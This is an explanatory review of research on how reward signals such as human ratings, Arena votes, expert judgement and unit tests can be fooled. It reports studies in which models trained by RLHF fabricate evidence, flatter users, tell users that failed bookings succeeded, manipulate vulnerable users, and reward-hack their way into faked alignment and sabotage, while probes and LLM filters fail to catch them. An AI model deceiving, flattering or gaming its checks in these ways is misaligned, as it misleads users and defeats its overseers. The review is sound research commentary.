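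Carelessness does not explain the results. The judges used their full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds on average) than on those it wrote before (540 seconds). A few gullible people did not cause the rise in errors either, because the error rate went up for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the experiment.

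The reading model made up evidence for wrong answers both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and the made-up evidence was plausible. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had fabricated.

After RLHF, the model's programs were harder to read, so judges had to rely on running tests. In one case, the new program passed every test its judges wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The model's program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set for the same problem, but its layout was so clear that judges could easily find the mistake.

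The researchers also trained models using actual correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the larger rise came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues tested a lie detector, a probe that reads the activity inside a model's network, much like the classifier in SOLiD. It was nearly perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF. A model that has learned to produce plausible mistakes may not represent them internally as lies.

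### Stories that the reward model never saw

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They had planned to build on the reading experiment and had reproduced its automated part, with the Arena reward model. But the model they trained chose the same letter, A in some runs and B in others, about 98% of the time. They looked through the original code and found two problems:

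- The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.
- The model in training received only the first 482 tokens or so of each story. GPT-4o, which Chandna and colleagues used to compare the shortened stories with the originals, judged that 86% to 88% of them did not contain enough information to settle the question.

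The model could therefore only guess on most questions. Since it could not raise its reward by answering correctly more often, it could do so mainly by making its answers sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and revised the prompts so that, for example, the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

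To separate the effects, they kept the new model and prompts but took the stories away again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the stories explains most of the gain. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They had treated that decline as reward hacking, and either the newer model or the new prompts had removed it. They did not test which.

That last result offers limited reassurance, because if the reward rises while accuracy stays flat, the arguments are improving in some way other than correctness. Only human judges could have shown whether the arguments had also become more misleading, and Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. They also retrained only in this one setting because their computing budget was small.

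The critics had a milder complaint about the programming task. The training code cut off the end of about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused judges. The critics did not retrain the programming model, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### What the dispute leaves standing

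Chandna and colleagues published their critique with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who said that the reward model's limited information was part of the design. They wanted the reward to mimic supervision by someone in a hurry, who can't check a long article for every answer. They added that developers with less computing power often cut texts short, and that they had not used prompts, examples or rewards to tell the model to deceive people.

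The reward model is only partly comparable to a hurried person. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, or use that time to search the passage for a suspicious quotation, whereas the reward model could not look anything up. The reply cites earlier debate studies in which judges also lacked the full story, but software in those studies marked genuine quotations for them.

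Chandna and colleagues also objected that the paper never mentioned the missing stories. This is slightly unfair, since an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs and the stories are not among them. But the paper calls its setup a standard RLHF pipeline, and a developer who wanted accurate answers about a text would normally supply the text.

The critics do not dispute the human measurements. Judges who had the passage and earned more for correct verdicts accepted far more wrong answers after training. The reading experiments are therefore good evidence of what happens when a developer rewards arguments without checking them against the source and the model can't find the right answer, but poor evidence of how large the effect would be in a well-built system. The programming result is stronger evidence because the two-test reward was a reasonable imitation of what judges did.

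The critics have shown, at least in one setting, that a model given the evidence can earn more reward by becoming more accurate. It is unknown whether the mistakes it still makes (28% of its answers) would fool people more or less often than before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in real products, though through user feedback rather than annotator feedback.

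The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

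OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback probably increased the sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said simply that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

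Thumbs-up ratings counted in testing the update as well as in training it, and users' approval influenced the decision to release it. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The group seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations looked good too. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

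It is uncertain how much user feedback was to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. Supporters of human approval can also point out that user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the problem, two days after the full release. OpenAI continued to use feedback afterwards, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, formally consider behaviour such as deception before each release, and test for sycophancy.

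Developers may sometimes make models sycophantic on purpose. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, claimed that developers used RLHF to make a chatbot more sycophantic after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities, according to The Decoder's news report *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

### Models trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what a model can learn from this kind of reward. (Carroll later co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment.) They started with a version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings,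 then repeated the process with the updated model. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which works with single thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels and so doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

The model learned different habits in four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip.
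- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** Users hinted at their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

The model behaved well at first in nearly all cases, but these habits appeared within a few rounds. The booking result closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an agent that hides error messages, except that here the model discovered the trick in conversation.

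In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy, so the researchers made most of the therapy users sensible. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and to treat everyone else properly.

A model that encouraged everybody would lose far more approval than it gained, because 98% of users would object. But the model could please both groups by adapting its answers to users' background descriptions, which implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing no vulnerable users, so spot checks would often miss the problem.

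Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having a language model filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead. Models can learn to exploit LLM judges, just as they can exploit people. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training.

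No real users took part, so the experiment can't show how common this behavior would be in practice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback is not representative in every setting, and they call the advice setting unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. Real users also rarely come with a description written to suggest that they are gullible. The result could still matter because a small minority of gullible users could be enough to produce the behavior, and many chatbots now remember a good deal about the people they talk to.

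### Claims that stop following beliefs

A chatbot that wrongly tells a customer that a flight is booked may have lost track of the facts, or it may still have the correct information but no longer report it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two cases in *Machine Bullshit*. They reused chatbots they had trained on a simulated customer's immediate ratings in an earlier shopping experiment, and varied the information the chatbots had about the cheapest product.

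| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF | Claimed the feature was there, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To compare these claims with what the model believed, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its degree of belief. They then calculated:

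index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index measures how little a model's claims depend on its beliefs. The name refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. The index is near 0 when the claims closely follow the beliefs and 1 when the two are unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the facts more than confused about them.

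They also measured which habits most reduced the customer's real benefit, using the earlier experiment's scale from −1 to 1. After RLHF, the worst was *paltering*, or misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering was associated with a 0.89 drop in benefit, compared with 0.49 before RLHF. It would be hard to catch by checking each sentence separately, since every sentence can be true.

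The effect was smaller outside the shopping task, which rewards deception unusually strongly. Across 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant, Liang and colleagues report increases of about 8% to 10% in four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, compared with 27% to 58% in the shopping task. The language model that rated the responses agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the human raters agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

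### Trust in advisers who agree

Simulated users may be easier to please than real ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how real people respond to a chatbot that takes their side in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, in versions available between March and August 2025, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

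The article's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but its more detailed results are in percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed users' actions 39% of the time and the models' average was 48 points higher, or about 87%, more than twice the human rate. A 49% relative increase would give only about 58%. The Decoder also reads the chart in percentage points, with individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate.

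The figure of 49 is probably the average for three sets of questions: 48 on general advice, 51 on disputes from a Reddit forum where users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 47 on descriptions of harmful acts. For the harmful acts, 47% is the models' own rate of endorsement, and there is no human rate to compare it with. The percentages for advice and harmful acts exclude replies that did not clearly take a side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies remained.

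Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the writer in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

Participants who received support felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a scale from 1 to 7 in the imagined disputes and by 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

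Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they said they were 13% more likely to use that chatbot again. They also trusted its competence and integrity more. People rated a reply lower when they were told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

The comparison exaggerates how far people prefer flattery to good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reports that one chatbot in the live conversations was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither chatbot gave balanced advice, and some participants may have rated the second one lower because it was harsh. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have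 been right to feel more confident. The imagined disputes are better evidence on whether such confidence was justified, because the forum had already judged the writer to be in the wrong.

These experiments also did not train a model on the participants' ratings. They show only that such ratings would favour the supportive chatbot. Strong optimisation could then amplify that preference.

Ratings collected later might be less favourable. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million conversations and found that some had undermined users' ability to make their own decisions. Users had at first rated these conversations positively, as Liang and colleagues' shoppers did before they learned what they had bought.

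## Whether votes and expert ratings measure correctness

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to chatbots that took their side. Public comparisons use similar ratings to rank models. A misleading ranking can do harm even if nobody trains on it, because companies and users rely on rankings to choose a model. The approval-rate calculation showed that a less accurate model can get a higher approval rate when judges accept more of its mistakes. How often this happens depends on who the judges are and how closely they check the answers.

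### From votes to a ranking

Arena, a site where visitors vote for one of two anonymous answers, runs the best-known public ranking. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service earns $100 million a year.

Counting wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents, so Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together. The formula is the one behind reward models, except that each score belongs to a language model instead of a single answer. Arena uses the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

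P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) / 400))

Arena's November 22 text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9.24 million votes (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Leaving ties aside, the rating formula predicts that voters would choose Carbon over Argon 51% of the time, and over Claude Fable 5.2, in eighth place with 1,502 points, about 54% of the time.

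Fable 5.2 was also one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company, though Arena ranked Fable 5.2 first in creative writing. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings, explains that gaps within the margin of error count as ties and that the scores reflect users' preferences, not absolute ability. Perhaps the newer model is no better at the everyday questions people bring to the site, or perhaps it is better and voters can't tell; the votes are consistent with both.

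### Testing many versions and publishing one

The Bradley-Terry method assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena was breaking this assumption by letting companies test unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in early 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They started the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to voters less often than its rivals.

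Choosing the best of several scores raises a model's result even if the versions tested are identical. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If a company tested 27 identical copies with that margin, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average. Adding 21 points would move the eighth-placed model on the November 2026 list to second.

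The site, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, and said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated that private testing added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrank towards zero as people voted on the released model. It said the paper's estimate of 100 points came from a simulation that used an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

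New votes correct for luck, but a version chosen because voters really prefer it keeps its advantage. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, although chance may account for some of that gap. LMArena sees this kind of choice as a benefit, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". The programmer Simon Willison, responding to an earlier reply from the site, thought the practice encouraged companies to game the system. Picking the highest-scoring of N versions, like picking the highest-scoring of N answers, strengthens whatever voters reward, whether that is accuracy or charm.

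A further experiment suggests that a model can adapt to Arena without improving much at other tasks. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts marked by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much better the model would have done with real voters.

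### Length, formatting and confidence

In August 2024 the site's own researchers tried to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

score gap = (A's strength − B's strength) + (style weight × style difference)

For length, the style difference is (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The researchers calculated similar differences for headings, bold text and lists, then fitted a model to estimate how much each feature swayed voters.

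Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only existing votes. Some answers are long because they explain their reasoning, and the adjustment may take away credit they deserve. It also can't correct for errors that voters miss. If two answers have the same length and layout and one confidently gives a false date, the style terms are zero and the false answer can still win.

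Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how confident wording affects judges by telling models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality and another looked for specific kinds of error. The researchers then marked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

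Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were correlated at 0.68, though this may be partly because better answers sound more confident. The study used models from 2023 and its authors made the reference marks themselves, so the direction of the bias is more important than the exact figures.

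Arena has since added measures that depend less on preference. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes a preliminary alignment ranking based on whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) also lists a Bash Reliability score for agents that run commands on a computer.

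### Careful checking that misses the error

A visitor to a voting site has little reason to spend ten minutes checking an answer. People responsible for the work should check it more carefully, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how they do so. In the study, 36 people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks provided. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent before submitting the work.

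They fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. When they failed to fix it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They had usually done some checking:

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
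| Fixed it this way | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in other ways. In one task, the agent's code for a running bill ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the error. To find it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, but participants' confidence barely changed and predicted success no better than before. The success rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Some participants said they would have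 checked more if the stakes had been higher. A developer who counted accepted work as successful would have counted all 71 cases, including the 43 in which the code was still wrong.

Subject experts can miss errors for a different reason. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, from factual accuracy to pacing. The participants first scored the videos on their own, then saw an LLM judge's scores and explanations. The researchers had replaced some of the judge's scores with false ones at least two points away from the originals. The participants knew that the judge could be wrong but not that any scores had been altered.

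The experts caught 44% of the false scores, meaning they rated their agreement with those scores at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also rejected 10% of the scores that were about right. Larger errors were easier to spot, but the experts still missed 45% of errors of four points on a five-point scale.

The experts changed their own ratings only 21% of the time after seeing a false score and 17% of the time after seeing a good one. An expert who rejects a false score has good reason to keep their own, but changing their ratings so rarely also limited how much the experts gained from good scores. Where the judge's scores were genuine, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Even that small gain is uncertain, because a single researcher set the reference scores after reading the judge's comments, and no comparison group rated the videos twice without help.

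These planted errors were in the judge's scores, not in the videos, so the 44% measures how well people check an evaluator. One video did contain a mistake. It put DNA copying in a stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but DNA is copied before meiosis begins. The LLM judge caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation when working alone, and one mentioned not knowing enough to judge it. The experts had been recruited for their teaching experience, not their knowledge of biology, so their failure to catch it shows how much expert ratings depend on matching the expert to the question.

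People can also misjudge the results of their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but AI had increased that time by 19%.

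The developers used tools from early 2025, mainly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. The gap between perceived and actual time savings is relevant to user feedback for longer. Each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, and had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. If asked whether the tool saved time, they would have given the wrong answer, even though they had seen the outcome.

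### What expert judgement adds

These failures don't show that an automatic measure would do better on open-ended work. Arnal and colleagues had experts grade answers to 413 European business questions, and they argue that human evaluation is still the best method for such tasks. They counted a question as solved if an answer averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general qualities and met at least 60% of the items on a checklist written with the question. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. Expert-written answers solved 92.4% of the 33 questions that had them.

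The checklist improved agreement. Two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.29 for general qualities and 0.52 for the checklist. It is easier to agree on whether a plan mentions consulting the works council than on whether its reasoning deserves a 3 or a 4. The checklist also predated the answers, so a persuasive answer couldn't change the requirements.

Simple measures of shared wording between a model's answer and an expert's were of little use for ranking the models. Rankings by an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreed with an individual expert's better than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.34 on Kendall's tau). Arnal and colleagues consider this an artefact, because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. It gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 and the worst 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04.

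But stretching the scores without changing their order does not affect Kendall's tau. The LLM judge also put the six models in the same overall order as the experts, whose grading took more than 4,000 hours. The experts' scores are more useful for deciding whether an answer is good enough to use, because that depends on the level of the score as well as the order. Arnal and colleagues did not compare the experts' or the LLM judge's scores with the results of real business decisions, so their study can't show which was more often right.

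Expert judgement can also go into the instructions for an automatic judge. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how the company Forum AI did this for AI answers about the news:

1. Senior experts assessed sample answers and explained their reasoning in interviews.
2. The company turned the explanations into written standards, such as how to classify a source.
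3. Other experts applied the standards independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements.
4. Engineers adjusted an LLM judge until it reproduced the experts' decisions, then tested it on new examples.

The researchers compared this judge with two that coding agents had built from a brief description of the task, without the experts' standards or decisions. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each judge agreed with the experts about which sources were bad. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The expert-guided judge scored 0.79, while the other two scored 0.03 and 0.30.

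Some of this gap comes from how the experts defined a bad source. They included commercial content, informal sources and state-controlled outlets, and the coding agents had to invent their own scales without knowing this. The result shows that a capable model won't guess a profession's standards and that writing them down helps a great deal, but not that the other judges were worse at recognising false statements. Goldfarb and colleagues have not yet validated their method for factual accuracy, and they accept that "expert consensus is not the same as objective truth". Even the expert-guided judge agreed only modestly with the experts about the sourcing of whole answers (rank correlation 0.37).

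### Blind comparison of finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses expert approval to evaluate models on the kind of work people are paid to do. Professionals from the relevant industry compare a model's finished work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the model's is better, as good or worse. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

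This design avoids several weaknesses of public voting. The judges know the field, the tasks resemble real assignments, and the model's work is compared with work a professional produced, which may also have faults. If judges are equally lenient towards both, their leniency largely cancels out. It doesn't if the model's mistakes are harder to see than the professional's, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues found after RLHF.

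One of the tasks is a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. An accountant comparing two versions can see that one leaves out a category of expenses or is hard to follow, but has to open the source file to catch a figure that was copied wrongly. Appearance also affects the verdict, and Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on aesthetics such as document formatting. The comparison is not always blind in practice, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

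A win rate also doesn't reflect the size of each win or loss. A model that does slightly better than the human on 90 tasks and makes a disastrous mistake on each of the other 10 scores 90%. Someone deciding whether to use the model for accounting would need to know about those 10 mistakes.

Expert comparisons are expensive, and some researchers have replaced the experts with language models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used GDPval's tasks but had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite choose between the human's work and the AI's. The researchers gave the model the source files and a rubric, and balanced the order in which it saw the two pieces of work. They also compared its verdicts with those of two other models, and each pair of models agreed 72% to 77% of the time. These rates measure consistency between models rather than correctness, since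 models that miss the same error can agree on the wrong verdict.

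## Whether verifiable outcomes measure what people want

An accountant and an LLM judge may both overlook a wrongly copied figure, but a program that compares it with the source file will catch it. However, rewarding a model for passing a check gives it no incentive to achieve any part of the goal that the check doesn't cover.

### Tests that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

AI companies have long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, to show how well their models fix bugs in software. Each problem comes from a bug reported in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the unfixed code, and hidden tests check its fix. Some tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that the fix broke nothing else. Three engineers reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

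OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They demanded details that the problem description did not require, such as a function with a particular name, so many correct repairs failed.
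- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault, but the tests checked for repairs to three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

Problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely than most to be broken, so the 59.4% rate among the 138 audited problems does not apply to all 500. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362.

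Narrow tests would also distort training. Suppose all eight attempts in a GRPO group repair the fault, but only one happens to use the function name that the tests expect. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven equally good ones get −0.38 each, so the model learns to guess function names.

A model may also pass a coding test only because it saw the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the required parameter. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from at least some problems.

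OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken problems, and human engineers counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable problems at 15% to 24%.

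Some of the flaws make the benchmark too easy. For 9.4% of the problems, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

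### Code that passes the tests but fails review

A project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into its code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, written by five AI models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

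The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Also on the adjusted scale, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

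Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. In other cases, the change broke other code or did not fix the original fault, so the maintainers caught errors that the tests missed. This is good evidence for keeping expert approval alongside automatic checks. Wen and colleagues' student judges accepted nearly half of the wrong programs a model wrote after RLHF, but the maintainers already knew the code and what a good change to it should look like.

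The maintainers' verdicts were still noisy, since they rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. METR therefore also counted a change as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their scores on the tests.

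The models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim the models could not write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

METR found few correct changes among those the tests had rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had chosen problems that o3 kept failing. A maintainer may also reject a working change because the code is poor, which would hide the tests' mistake in failing it.

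### Passing the check without doing the task

A model can also learn to pass a check by cheating, and this can affect how it behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious people and trying to sabotage work. After RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

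The researchers found three remedies that worked:

- preventing the cheating in the first place;
- using more varied situations in the safety training;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, which they call *inoculation prompting*.

Under the last remedy, the model still cheats but does not develop the other bad behaviour, perhaps because it no longer learns to associate a high reward with breaking the rules. The experiment shows what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads to this, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat.

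Laws and regulations can have the same weakness as programming tests, since a person or company can comply with the wording and still defeat the purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated institutions to see whether a model would learn to do this. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed loopholes. They rewarded a model for getting good results under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, they added a rule against it and continued training.

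The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. An untrained copy found 54% when the researchers sampled the same number of answers from it, so most of the ability was there before training. The model's pretraining data may also have included descriptions of some of the loopholes, since they were publicly documented. Closing loopholes one by one did not end the problem, because training then favoured subtler ones. A language model simulated the outcomes, so the study can't show how well these strategies would work in reality.

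### Scores that reward guessing

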